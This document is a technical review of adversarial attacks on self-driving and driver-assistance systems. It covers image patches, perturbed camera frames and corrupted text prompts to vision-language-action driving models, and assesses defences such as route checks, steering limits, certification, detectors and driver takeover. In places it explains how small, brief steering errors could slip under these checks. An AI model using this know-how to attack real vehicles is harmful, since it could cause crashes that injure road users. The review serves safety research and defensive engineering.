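Autopilot's reminders to hold the wheel were much too slow to help with this kind of error. The first audible warning came 15 seconds after a visual one, and the second another 10 seconds later. In the car's final 19 minutes on Autopilot, the driver received two visual warnings, one of which was followed by an audible warning.

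The crash site was dangerous. In the three years before the crash, vehicles had struck the crash cushion in front of the barrier at least five times. One had hit it eleven days earlier, and nobody had replaced the cushion. The NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived with a working cushion. Elsewhere on the same highway, the car might not have hit anything after an identical steering error.

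The report also reviews three other crashes with Autopilot active, in Williston, Culver City and Delray Beach. The Mountain View crash began with a steering error, but in these three the cars hit a fire truck or a lorry's trailer in front of them because of failures in braking and attention.

### A truck that followed an old command

On 6 April 2022, a truck operated by TuSimple, a developer of self-driving trucks, veered left on a highway in Tucson, Arizona, and touched a concrete barrier. Nobody was hurt. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022), TuSimple told the regulator NHTSA that the driver and a test engineer had tried to engage the driving system before its computer was ready. According to an internal company report, described by the Wall Street Journal and cited by the magazine, the truck carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half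 minutes old and should have been erased.

In the TuSimple truck crash, the steering command was dangerous because of its timing. The left turn may have been correct when the computer issued it, though the published accounts don't say what it was for. Two and a half minutes later, at 65 mph, the command steered the truck toward a barrier. The error was not small, however. FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash* describes a sharp turn across a lane of traffic.

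The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, tried to steer back but regained control only after the truck had touched the barrier. The crash only scuffed a tyre and damaged a radar unit. None of these accounts gives the steering angle or the time between the turn and the contact, so its timing can't be compared with the 1.39 seconds in the simulation. The crash does show that an attentive driver can react too late to prevent contact but still prevent a more serious crash.

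TuSimple blamed human error. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University disagreed, arguing that a truck should not respond to commands even a few hundredths of a second old and that the system should never allow such a sharp turn at 65 mph. TuSimple (2023) later announced that the federal truck-safety agency had closed its investigation without penalties.

### Would anyone recognise an attack?

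Neither the NTSB, in its findings on Mountain View, nor TuSimple, in its own account, attributed the steering error to an attacker. Both crashes show that a wrong steering command can reach the wheels and cause a crash before the driver corrects it, but they are not evidence that anyone has done this on purpose.

A deliberate steering error could also be hard to tell from an accidental one. The NTSB found that most event data recorders do not store data about the driving automation. Even the unusually detailed records from Mountain View, as published, contain only one steering reading per second. A 0.2-second disturbance could fall between two readings, and investigators would see only that the car had changed direction.

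## What stands between the predicted angle and the wheels

In the TuSimple crash, a truck turned left where a left turn made no sense. Many driving systems contain software that should prevent this. The software can weaken, delay or replace a false prediction before it reaches the steering, so a perturbation that changes the predicted path doesn't always change the path the car takes.

### From waypoints to a steering command

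*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists nine open-source agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a yearly competition for driving software in the CARLA simulator. Six, including all four from 2022 and 2023, predict waypoints. CILRS, the network on which UniAda produced its largest steering errors, dates from 2019 and outputs control commands directly.

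With waypoints, the conversion starts from an aim angle, the direction from the car to a point on the planned path. If that point lies 4 metres ahead and 0.35 metres to the left, the aim angle is 5° to the left. To reach the point along a single arc, a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres needs a steering angle of 6.7° at the front wheels. If the point is twice as far away in the same direction, the steering angle is only 3.4°.

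A PID controller then turns the aim angle into a steering command. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms that the controller adds up:

u = K_P · e + K_I · ∫e dt + K_D · de/dt

Here u is the steering command, e is the error the controller is meant to remove (in this case the aim angle), and the three K's are fixed weights. The proportional term depends on the current aim angle. The integral term grows as long as the aim angle stays on one side of zero, which helps against steady disturbances such as a crosswind. The derivative term depends on how fast the aim angle is changing and reduces overshoot.

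A false aim angle that lasts for one frame affects the proportional term only during that frame. The derivative term jolts the steering to one side when the false angle appears and to the other when it disappears. The integral term changes little in a single frame, but the change remains until an error in the other direction cancels it. The weights on these three terms therefore determine whether the controller dampens or amplifies a brief attack.

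A steady false angle, by contrast, holds the car off centre, because the controller steers until the falsified aim angle is zero. Suppose that when the car is off centre on a straight road, the network plans a straight path that reaches the centre D metres ahead. A constant error b in the aim angle then leaves the car about D · tan(b) metres off centre. If D is 20 metres, an error of 1° puts the car 0.35 metres off centre, and an error of 5° puts it 1.75 metres off, which is outside the lane. A PID controller can't remove this bias, because it has no other measurement of where the path should go.

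### Checking the plan against the route

Two of the nine agents, NEAT and TCP, do have another measurement, the GPS target points along their route. If the predicted waypoints point too far away from the next target, these agents steer towards the target instead. Each has its own thresholds for the size of the difference and the distance at which the rule applies.

A rule like this is much better at catching a wrong turn than a lane departure. If a car drives straight on at a right-angled corner, its next target is soon far off to one side. But when a car has drifted 0.9 metres off centre on a straight road, a target 30 metres ahead in the middle of the lane is only 1.7° from straight ahead. A sideways GPS error of 3 metres would shift the target's direction by 5.7°, so on a real road, a rule loose enough to tolerate such errors would rarely react to a car leaving its lane.

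The rules can also do harm. Wong and colleagues cite Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, who found that GPS-based rules can cause driving errors when nobody is attacking the car.

### How hard the car may turn

UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a human supervises. It came into force on 22 September 2024, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations. In the original text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, the manufacturer specifies a sideways acceleration up to which the system must keep the vehicle from unintentionally crossing a lane marking. This value may not exceed 3 m/s² for cars and vans, or 2.5 m/s² for buses and lorries. The regulation also limits sideways jerk, the rate at which the sideways acceleration changes, to 5 m/s³ averaged over half a second. (The United Nations (2025) has since circulated amendments, so later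 versions may differ.)

The first rule limits a value that the manufacturer declares, not every acceleration that a false command might cause. The same numbers appear in ISO 11270, a standard for lane keeping assistance. iTeh Standards' *Intelligent transport systems*, a summary of that standard, gives example limits of 3 for acceleration and 5 for jerk in systems that operate between 20 and 30 metres per second or over a wider range.

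Openpilot's limits follow ISO 11270 and ISO 15622. Comma.ai's *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* gives three principles: the driver must always pay attention, the driver must always be able to take over immediately, and the car must not change its trajectory too quickly for the driver to react safely. Comma.ai calculates that at the limits the car takes 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways.

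That figure depends on how one reads the jerk limit. If the sideways acceleration rises at a steady 5 m/s³ until it reaches 3 m/s², the car needs 1.1 seconds to move one metre sideways. If the limit applies only to the average jerk over half a second, the acceleration can jump to 2.5 m/s² at once, and the car needs 0.88 seconds, which matches comma.ai's figure.

Either way, the limits don't give an average driver enough time to react. In 2.5 seconds, the reaction time that Sato and colleagues assumed, a car at the limits would move about 7 metres sideways, or roughly two lanes. Regulation No. 171 also requires more broadly that the system's actions, including those that result from failures, "remain controllable for the driver", allowing for reaction time. The regulation lists driver monitoring and limits on the steering output among the ways to achieve this, but the numerical limits alone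 are not enough.

The next table converts a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s² into a steering angle for a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase. The last column uses the tyre slip measured on the Nissan Leaf.

| Speed | Steering angle, no tyre slip | Steering angle, with tyre slip |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s (22 km/h) | 12.7° | 13.7° |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 4.6° | 5.7° |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 1.2° | 2.2° |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 0.5° | 1.6° |

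At 20 metres per second, an acceleration limit would cut the 12° error from Wu and colleagues' image-specific attack to 1.2° or 2.2°. It would not reduce an error of 1°, which is enough to take an uncorrected car out of its lane in about a second. Such limits mainly remove large errors, so an attacker would be left with small ones. Simulated attacks on openpilot are consistent with this, since they drove the car into a guardrail with commands that stayed within openpilot's own limits.

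The jerk limit also restricts how fast the wheels may turn. At 20 metres per second and without tyre slip, a jerk limit of 5 m/s³ corresponds to about 1.9° per second at the front wheels. This is close to the figure of about 1.4° per second calculated earlier for openpilot 0.7.0.

In a sharp corner, an acceleration limit gives almost no protection against running wide, because turning too little lowers the car's sideways acceleration. Taking the 15-metre corner at 6 metres per second requires 2.4 m/s². If the steering falls 2° short, the acceleration drops to 1.9 m/s², which is further from the limit. The jerk limit would delay this drop by only about a tenth of a second.

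The limit can also contribute to the failure. At 8 metres per second the same corner needs 4.3 m/s², but a car limited to 3 m/s² can't turn in a radius smaller than 21 metres, so it would run wide even with a correct prediction. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020) reports that the British government, apparently concerned about a similar problem, proposed letting one category of automatic steering exceed the maximum where the vehicle couldn't otherwise hold its lane, for example on a tightening curve. The proposal concerned an older UN steering regulation, and a later one superseded it.

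Regulation No. 171 requires that the system can adapt its speed to the curvature of the road. If an attacker makes the car enter a corner too fast, the steering limit could prevent it from turning sharply enough, even if the attack causes no steering error.

### Three agents, a straight road and a right turn

Wong and colleagues tested whether attacks get past the controller and the rules. They attacked three camera-based agents without changing the agents' code. NEAT predicts waypoints, Rails predicts control commands, and TCP predicts both. All three had driven the two test locations without an infraction. One was a straight road, where the attack was meant to steer the car left into the oncoming lane. The other was a right turn, where the attack was meant to make the car accelerate straight ahead and miss the turn. This second test is very close to Wu and colleagues' claim about corners.

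The attacker in this study knows the parameters of the network that processes the camera images, but doesn't know the controller or the rules and can't alter the GPS signal. The researchers first drove each agent through the location, five times on the straight and eight times in the turn, and recorded its camera images. They then optimised patches over these images so that the predicted path matched a target direction and speed. They revealed the route gradually during optimisation so that the patches would work in the first frames, when the car has to start deviating. Steering the car took two patches per location, each larger than the single patch needed to stop it.

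The researchers switched off CARLA's lighting effects for the patches because the simulator's daylight bleaches their colours, which was hard to model well. This gave the attacker an advantage that a printed patch would not have.

At first, every steering attack failed. The patches changed TCP's aim angle, which pointed left on the straight road and not far enough to the right in the turn. But the steering commands stayed much the same as in a normal drive, and the car made the turn. The table shows what happened when Wong and colleagues switched off the GPS rules, and when they replaced the network's aim angle with a constant false value.

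| Agent | Source of the false aim angle | With rules | Without rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Patches | Stayed in lane | Left its lane |
| TCP | Constant value | Stayed in lane | Left its lane |
| NEAT | Patches (right turn) | Stayed in lane | Stayed in lane |
| NEAT | Constant value | Stayed in lane | Left its lane |

The runs with a constant value set the aim angle directly, which gives complete control over what the network contributes. No perturbation of the image can give an attacker more control than that, yet the rules still kept the car in its lane. The result therefore applies to more than patches. At these locations, an attacker with access to the camera feed would also have failed if they had forced a constant left turn.

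The patches failed on NEAT even without the rules. Wong and colleagues think the PID controller is probably the reason. But the same controller let the constant value through, so it doesn't block false angles in general. More likely, the patches' effect was too weak or too brief to outweigh the correct aim angles before and after it, since the patches only weakened the right turn and did not reverse it.

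### Stopping was easier

In the stopping attacks, a single patch on the straight road made all three agents stop the car and fail to complete the route. In further tests on TCP, neither a patch of random noise nor a patch optimised without allowing for colour and lighting stopped the car. All three runs of these tests gave the same result.

The GPS rules can't help here, because they correct the direction of the planned path and a stopped car is still on its route. To stop the car, the patch only has to pull the waypoints close to the car's current position, and no other part of the agent seems to have checked for this. Braking for no reason can be dangerous, especially with a lorry close behind, but it is a different danger from the one Wu and colleagues describe, and a steering limit doesn't prevent it.

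### What this means for sharp corners

An attack that looks strong when measured by the network's output alone can leave the car's path unchanged, as the tests on TCP show for turns. A changed angle is therefore not enough to show that the car will miss a corner, though it may still do so.

The evidence comes from one turn and one straight road in a single simulated town. Wong and colleagues report no steering attack on Rails, which turns camera images into control commands and receives no GPS targets. Rails is the agent most similar to the simple steering network that Wu and colleagues attacked, and the one on which a steering attack would have been most likely to succeed.

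The agents are also several years old, and more recent ones may have better controllers or no such rules. Sato and colleagues' road patches got past the controller and steering limits of openpilot 0.7.0. To rely on a route check, a company would need positions accurate enough to place the car within its lane, which ordinary GPS doesn't provide.

The attacker also did not account for TCP's rules. These rules alone make a steering attack impossible in at least 30% of the locations in the test town. Elsewhere, the controller or the network's own corrections might still defeat an attack. An attacker who knew the thresholds could look for places where the rules don't block steering attacks, or keep the false aim angle just small enough not to trigger the rule. Wong and colleagues propose that future work study attackers who know an agent's code and settings.

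A small error of this kind would be a fairer test of Wu and colleagues' claim. The patches were meant to send the car into the oncoming lane or straight past a turn, and a route check catches such large deviations. Nobody has yet shown what happens to TCP if its aim angle is off by a degree or two throughout a bend. The car might drift toward the outside of the bend without ever pointing far enough from its target to trigger the rule, or the network might correct the drift in time.

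Finally, the protection depends on the GPS signal being genuine. That is a reasonable assumption if the attacker can only paint a road, but less so for the intruder that Chernikova and colleagues imagined, who might be able to forge the car's position as well as its camera images.

### Garbled text and a planned path

Attackers can also alter the text prompts given to the newest driving models. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, which are vision-language-action models, take in camera images and a text prompt, write a short explanation of what they are about to do, and output a path. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) corrupted only the text, changing capital letters, scrambling words and altering characters, much as a faulty speech-to-text system might.

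In the closed-loop test, they ran two versions of the model on 50 clips in AlpaSim, a driving simulator from NVIDIA, and corrupted the text at random every time the model ran. They didn't search for especially harmful corruptions, because there would be no time for this in a real car. At each step, they measured how far the car was from its position in the reference drive, and subtracted the corresponding distance from a run with clean text. They counted an attack as successful if the difference exceeded 0.5 metres for at least four steps in a row. The table shows how the success rate depends on that threshold.

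| Threshold | Alpamayo1 | Alpamayo1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 72% | 48% |
| 1 m | 58% | 34% |
| 2 m | 44% | 26% |
| 3 m | 32% | 20% |

The figures of 72% and 48% are not rates of lane departure, because half a metre is less than the 0.9-metre lane margin in the examples above, and the distance also includes differences along the road. At 10 metres per second, a car that is a twentieth of a second late is half a metre from where it should be, even if it is centred in its lane. Teymoorianfard and colleagues did not measure steering angles, so braking a little earlier and steering a little wrong can look the same in their results.

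Two runs of a simulation can also differ by chance, and subtracting a single clean run doesn't remove that difference. Comparing two clean runs would show how much of the 72% the corrupted text can account for.

Teymoorianfard and colleagues separately counted collisions, cars off the road and cars in the wrong lane. On Alpamayo1, successful attacks added about three or four collisions. Alpamayo1.5 often left the road even with clean text, and some corruptions made it do so less often. The size of the deviation also predicted danger poorly. The average excess deviation was 0.67 metres just before four Alpamayo1 collisions, but only 0.03 metres before six cases in which it left the road. In those six cases, either a few centimetres of deviation caused the car to leave the road, or it would have done so anyway.

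In open-loop tests, clean text with malicious instructions had little effect on the path, and the model's written explanation was only weakly related to its path. An attacker who uses garbled text can therefore disturb the car but has little control over where it goes, so the attack is poorly suited to pushing a car wide in a particular corner.

### One altered image in ten

*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a generative network to alter the camera image in ways meant to be invisible to people. The network compresses the image into a short code and traces that code back to random noise. The attack then slightly shifts the noise and the route by which the network turns the noise back into an image. Over 50 rounds, it adjusts these shifts to change the driving model's internal features as much as possible,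 especially in the lower part of the image, where the road is.

The attacker needs gradients only from the part of the model that processes images. The optimisation is meant only to disrupt and has no target angle, so the attacker can't choose between left and right.

On images from SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, the attack shifted the predicted waypoints by an average of 3.4 metres in daylight and succeeded 87% of the time. Success meant colliding, leaving the road, or deviating from the lane by more than a threshold that Zeng and colleagues don't give. Because the test was open-loop, these events can only describe where the predicted path would lead.

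SimLingo was also run in a closed loop on ten routes in CARLA, with an altered image injected every tenth frame. The table compares the new method with three older ones.

| Attack | Route completed | Off-road rate | Collisions, average per route | Routes on which the car got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Gradient-sign method, one step | 42% | 15% | 2.7 | 70% |
| Gradient-sign method, repeated | 23% | 16% | 2.4 | 70% |
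| NCF (changes colours) | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| Adversarial Flow Matching | 17% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% |

The off-road rate is probably the share of the drive that the car spent off the road, because a count out of ten routes couldn't give 40.06%. The new attack had by far the highest off-road rate, but the two gradient-sign attacks, whose changes to the image were far more visible, caused more collisions. Every attack in the table left the car stuck on at least six of the ten routes, so stopping was a common outcome for SimLingo, as it was for the three agents that Wong and colleagues tested.

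This is good evidence that altered images can make a current model drive off the road, but it isn't evidence about small steering errors, because Zeng and colleagues did not measure the steering angle and their attack eventually took the car more than 10 metres from its route. The result also doesn't contradict the failure of the steering attacks on TCP, since their description of SimLingo mentions no route check like TCP's.

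The attack would be hard to carry out on a moving car. Zeng and colleagues needed about 6.7 seconds to generate one image, but the attack uses a new image every half second (every tenth frame at 20 frames per second). This is possible in a simulator that pauses for each image, but not on a road. They suggest printing the patterns on billboards or traffic lights instead, but did not test this. Knowing only what type of network the car uses was also not enough. When they generated images for SimLingo and showed them to TransFuser, an agent that also uses laser range measurements, the success rate was 13%. Images generated for TransFuser and shown to SimLingo succeeded 47% of the time, but all six methods they compared scored between 45% and 51%, so the choice of method seems to have made little difference.

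The three studies measured quite different things in their closed-loop tests:

| Work | What the attacker altered | Criterion for success | Steering measured? | Collisions reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Patches in the scene | Lane infraction, or failure to complete the route | Yes | No |
| Teymoorianfard and colleagues | Text | Extra distance from the reference position | No | Yes, separately |
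| Zeng and colleagues | Every tenth camera image | No single criterion | No | Yes |

Zeng and colleagues also write that an altered frame at a critical time, such as just before an intersection, is enough to derail the planned path. They did not test this, because their attack struck at regular intervals for the whole drive. It's also unclear whether they left the nine frames between strikes unaltered, since they call the method a "temporal persistence strategy". This matters because Kos and Song's attack on Pong was much weaker when it left the frames in between unaltered.

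## Defences, and how they fare against brief attacks

GPS rules and PID controllers mainly stop large steering errors, and only after the network has made a wrong prediction. Engineers can also strengthen the network, check the camera images, correct the planned path, or rely on the brakes and the driver. A timed attack leaves these defences very little time to work, because at 20 metres per second an uncorrected steering error of 1° takes a car out of its lane in about a second.

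### Training the network on attacked images

Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training data and labels them with the correct steering. In its usual form, the training program searches for the perturbation that increases the network's error most, adjusts the network to reduce that error, and repeats both steps many times. The protection is part of the network, so it works from the first attacked frame.

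Deng and colleagues retrained each of their three steering networks five times, using images from a different attack each time. The table shows how often the attacks shifted DAVE-2's normalised steering output by more than 0.3, before and after training on the same kind of attack.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-sign, repeated | 31.8% | 12.0% |
| Optimised, image-specific | 99.3% | 90.3% |
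| Optimised, universal | 99.9% | 100% |
| Made by a second network, image-specific | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Made by a second network, universal | 96.4% | 89.5% |

Training helped against the gradient-sign attack but did little against the others. The 0.3 threshold may hide some progress, because an attack whose effect fell from 0.7 to 0.35 would still count as a success. Shifts below the threshold can also be dangerous.

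Deng and colleagues also tried defensive distillation, which trains a new network on an old one's outputs to smooth its gradients. On one network, this cut the success rate of the gradient-sign attack from about 60% to about 10%. It also weakened the optimised image-specific attack, but not the universal perturbations.

*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) extends adversarial training to UniAD and VAD, two networks that plan a path, by perturbing the signals between the parts of each network as well as the camera images. The training reduced the average distance between UniAD's planned positions and the correct ones from 2.43 to 1.72 metres under a repeated gradient attack, but raised it from 1.08 to 1.28 metres without an attack. These are averages over the next three seconds of the plan, so they don't show whether the car would leave its lane.

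Retraining harmed VAD more than it helped. It lowered the error under attack from 0.93 to 0.89 metres but raised the error without an attack from 0.73 to 1.08 metres, which is higher than the original network's error under attack. The retrained VAD also did better with the attack than without it, which makes the measurements doubtful.

### Attention layers

An attention layer multiplies the features a network extracts from an image by learned weights, so that some parts of the scene count more than others. Nadella, Barua and colleagues added such layers to two steering networks in *Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness of Steering Angle Prediction with Attention Mechanism* (2022). The layers reduced the mean squared error under attack by 6.5% to 56%, depending on the network and the attack.

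A 56% reduction in squared error makes the error itself only about a third smaller, in this case lowering the root mean squared error from 0.76 to 0.50. Nadella and colleagues give steering angles in radians, which would make these errors 43° and 29°. If 1 instead means full lock, as is usual with data from the Udacity simulator, they are 19° and 13°. Either way, the car would leave its lane almost as quickly with the attention layers as without them.

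Under a stronger, repeated attack on the same network, the error fell from 3.1 to 2.4. Both values exceed full lock on either scale, so the car would probably have turned its wheels as far as they go in both cases. Attention layers, like adversarial training, act without delay, but the error they leave is far too large for a defence against small deviations.

### Guaranteed limits on the steering error

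Tests show only how a network responds to the attacks tried. Certification calculates a limit that the network's output cannot exceed for any input in a given set. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, calculated such limits for four small steering networks in CARLA, though for bad visibility rather than attacks.

Researchers rendered the road from the same position in clear weather and again in fog, at night or in low sun, and considered every possible blend of each pair of images. A method called bound propagation then passes the whole range of blends through the network, layer by layer, and returns an interval that contains every steering angle the network could output for them. The interval may be wider than necessary.

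To decide how much steering error is acceptable, Ghalan and colleagues solved the drift formula for the error:

δ = 2 · L · m / (v² · T²)

where L is the wheelbase, m the lane margin, v the speed and T the time the error lasts. Their car had a margin of 0.668 metres and drove at 8.9 metres per second. They set T to 1.85 seconds, based on when cars on the simulated highway began to leave their lane. The result is a tolerance of 0.84°. At 20 metres per second it would be only 0.17°.

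On the highway, the certificates agreed with the simulated drives in all six combinations of network and bad visibility. On a second road, the method did not certify one network in fog or at night, although the network had driven safely in both. The calculation allows the fog to be thick at one point and thin at the next, and some of these sequences pushed the average steering error about 20% past the tolerance. Real fog doesn't change like that, but an attacker can change a perturbation from frame to frame.

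Another network steered worse in medium fog than in thick fog. With the fog at full strength, its average error was 0.69 times the tolerance. At 41% strength, the error was just over the tolerance, and the network left its lane on every lap. Testing a defence only against the strongest perturbation can therefore miss the worst case.

These certificates do not cover brief attacks, however, because the tolerance applies to the average error over the whole lap. On the second road, Ghalan and colleagues checked 133 positions. An error of 10° at one of them would add less than 0.1° to the average. The positions were also 1.6 seconds apart, so a one-second attack could fall between two of them. When Ghalan and colleagues used the worst single frame instead of the average, the criterion rejected networks that drove well. The worst average over any 1.85-second stretch might be a good compromise,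 but it would require a bound for every frame.

*Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) defends against attacks with randomized smoothing. The network processes many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and the controller uses the median prediction. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the adversarial perturbation has an L2 norm of at most σ, the median prediction for the attacked image stays between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the predictions for the unattacked image.

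This guarantee holds at every moment of the drive, so timing the attack doesn't help the attacker overcome it. But the guaranteed range can be wide. In an image of the size DAVE-2 uses, changing every value by one brightness level out of 255 gives an L2 norm of 0.78, on a scale where full brightness is 1. Even with noise of 0.25, which would make the road hard to see, the range runs from about the 0.1st to the 99.9th percentile of the network's predictions under that noise. The range is useful only if those predictions barely change under heavy noise. Even a guaranteed limit of 1° allows a dangerous drift if the error stays in one direction for a second.

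### Detecting altered images

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested how two driving agents, TransFuser and InterFuser, cope with altered camera images, and built a detector for such images. They simulated three attacks: sound waves that disturb the camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture, electromagnetic interference that adds coloured stripes, and a digital perturbation that adds ghost objects. In CARLA, they altered every frame, every fourth frame, or every eleventh frame (about twice a second). The table gives TransFuser's Driving Score on a 1.13-kilometre route, where it scored 100 without an attack.

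| Attack | Every frame | Every 4th frame | Every 11th frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.1 | 18 | 36 |
| Ghost objects, ε = 4 | 23 | 1 | 60 |
| Ghost objects, ε = 8 | 5 | 22 | 60 |
| Interference, low | 13 | 13 | 60 |
| Interference, medium | 70 | 100 | 22 |
| Interference, high | 0.3 | 100 | 22 |

Altering two frames a second was evidently enough to cause accidents. One collision with another vehicle lowers the score to 60, and two lower it to 36. InterFuser, which has a separate safety controller, was mostly less affected, but its score also fell to 13 in one of the intermittent attacks.

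The pattern in the table is irregular. Strong interference did no harm when applied to every fourth frame but caused a low score when applied to every eleventh. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the distortion covers something important in the image. That would support the idea of critical moments, but each score seems to come from a single drive on one route, so chance could also explain the difference.

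The accidents also had little to do with drifting out of the lane. Under the intermittent attacks, TransFuser's average distance from the lane centre exceeded its normal 0.23 metres in only one of 12 cases, although an average could hide a brief swerve. The finding supports the claim that brief attacks can be dangerous, but not that brief steering errors are.

The detector looks for inconsistencies between the images from three overlapping cameras, and between those images and the previous frame. It made no mistakes on 4,450 test samples from a different route. It takes 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation graphics card, so it could raise an alarm before the next frame arrives, which is fast enough for any attack described so far.

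A detector with a perfect score on 1,780 unaltered samples could have a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.17%. At that upper limit, it would raise one false alarm every 30 seconds at 20 frames per second. The test also used the same three attacks as the training. When Sahu and colleagues looked for unusual images without training on examples of the attacks, only the blurred ones stood out from normal images. A faint universal perturbation of the kind Wu and colleagues used might therefore go unnoticed.

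Sahu and colleagues did not test the detector against an attacker who knows how it works. They argue that such an attack would need extremely precise sound waves or electromagnetic signals. This is plausible for those two attacks, but an intruder who edits the images digitally could optimise a perturbation to mislead both the driving network and the detector.

Deng and colleagues tested a simpler check called feature squeezing. It runs the network on the original image and on a smoothed copy with fewer brightness levels, and raises an alarm if the two steering outputs differ too much. With a threshold of 0.05, it detected 78% of attacks and raised false alarms on 5% of normal images, or about once a second. If simplifying the image removes the perturbation completely, an attack that shifts the output by less than 0.05 goes undetected, which allows a steering error of up to 1.25° at 25° per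 unit.

An alarm alone doesn't keep the car in its lane. Sahu and colleagues propose switching to a backup controller that parks the car safely, but leave this to future work. A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 3.5 m/s² needs almost six seconds and 57 metres to stop, and it has to steer during that time. In a bend, it needs a path planned before the attack.

### Correcting the path, and what smoothing costs

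*End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes such a fallback for openpilot, which takes effect when the network's confidence in the lane lines falls below a threshold. To estimate uncertainty, the program runs the network 20 times with parts of it randomly switched off and compares the results. Aich and colleagues later used the same technique. The planner then gives more weight to the lane line with less uncertainty. The program also stores the network's outputs for the last seven frames, or 0.35 seconds, and uses the one with the highest confidence. Finally, it slows the car.

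In the LGSVL simulator, the road patches designed by Sato and colleagues pushed a car running the original openpilot at 20 metres per second 0.8 to 1.2 metres sideways. With the correction, the car moved 0.1 to 0.4 metres. That is within the 0.735-metre margin on a highway, but the upper value exceeds the 0.285-metre margin on a local road.

A patch also gives this defence some warning. Liang and colleagues saw the confidence fall when the car was about 10 metres from the patch, which is half a second at 20 metres per second. An attack on the camera feed can start without warning. If it lasts six frames or fewer, at least one of the seven stored outputs predates the attack. If it lasts longer, all seven come from altered images, and the correction depends on the uncertainty estimate alone.

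The correction also works only if the attack lowers the network's confidence. An attacker who knows this could optimise a perturbation that bends the path while keeping the confidence high, and the program would then keep using the original path. Jiao and colleagues did not test this case.

Another option is to smooth the steering all the time. Averaging the last seven predictions turns a 7° error in one frame into a 1° error in each of seven frames. The wheels turn less sharply, but the car's heading ends up equally wrong. A median works better because it ignores a few extreme values. The median of the last seven predictions removes any disturbance of up to three frames.

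But the median also delays genuine turns by three frames. At 20 frames per second, this is 0.15 seconds, and a car at 6 metres per second travels 0.9 metres in that time. In the right-angled corner calculated earlier, starting the turn 0.9 metres late uses up the whole lane margin. On a local road, where the margin is smaller, a delay of one frame is enough to use it up. A median that removes an attack delays the steering by as long as the attack lasts, so removing a half-second attack would make the car turn in 3 metres late. A planner can allow for a fixed delay by starting the turn early, but it has to predict the corner from further away.

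Jiao and colleagues' method avoids this delay in normal driving because it uses old outputs only when confidence is low. But if a sharp corner itself lowers confidence, the car may follow an outdated plan where it most needs a new one. Their test on recorded images used a straight highway, so it can't show whether this happens.

### Driver, brakes and learned mitigation

The last chance to prevent an accident comes after the wrong command has reached the wheels. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, compared several interventions using openpilot 0.9.7 in the simulator MetaDrive. They added a 3% deviation directly to the desired curvature in the network's output while the car drove over the supposed patch, rather than placing patches on the simulated road. The car travelled at 50 mph and approached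 a slower vehicle.

The table shows how many of these drives ended with the car leaving its lane or hitting a vehicle beside it. Unless stated otherwise, the simulated driver reacted after 2.5 seconds.

| Intervention | Accidents |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Learned mitigation | 60% |
| Automatic braking with falsified data | 60% |
| Automatic braking with an independent sensor | 59% |
| Driver and limits on commands | 54% |
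| Driver alone | 52% |
| Driver, limits and independent braking | 47% |
| Driver alone, reacting after 1 second | 23% |
| Driver alone, reacting after 3.5 seconds | 60% |

Even the best combination failed in almost half of the drives. Each row covers about 120 drives, so the best combination and the driver alone differ by only six accidents. A fast reaction helped far more than any additional system.

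Automatic braking isn't designed for sideways errors. It prevented some accidents because the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead, so the brakes engaged and stopped it before it left its lane. On an empty road, nothing would trigger them. Automatic braking can also interfere with the driver's steering. When Chen and colleagues falsified both the curvature and the distance to the vehicle ahead, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but the driver with automatic braking prevented only 50% to 52%, because the brakes had priority over the driver's steering.

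The learned mitigation is a small network that predicts the correct steering and acceleration from the last 0.2 seconds of driving. It takes over when the accumulated difference between its commands and openpilot's exceeds a threshold. Chen and colleagues gave it data that the attack could not alter, but it prevented only 40% of accidents. Because the mitigation makes a fixed allowance for normal differences, a small enough steering error never accumulates, and a larger one takes time to reach the threshold.

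The size of the steering error is again uncertain. Chen and colleagues equate the deviation with a change of up to 10° in the steering angle. If they mean the angle of the steering wheel, the front wheels were off by up to about 0.7°, assuming a steering ratio of 15. At 50 mph, a constant 0.7° error would move the car 0.9 metres sideways in about 0.9 seconds, too quickly for a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react.

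This driver still prevented 48% of accidents, perhaps partly because of the rules of the simulation. The driver's reaction time began when the car came within half a metre of a lane line. In four of the six traffic scenarios, openpilot got that close without any attack, so some drivers may have begun to react before the attack started.

### Slowing before a bend

When Chen and colleagues falsified only the distance to the vehicle ahead in simulations of Openpilot, 17.5% of the drives ended in a sideways accident, because the car took a curve too fast or changed lanes to avoid a collision.

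In the 15-metre corner, a car whose steering falls 2° short crosses the outer line after about 11.5 metres if nothing corrects it. If the tyres don't slip, slowing down doesn't change this distance, but the car takes 2.9 seconds to cover it at 4 metres per second and 1.9 seconds at 6. At the slower speed, a driver who reacts in 2.5 seconds can at least begin to steer before the car reaches the line.

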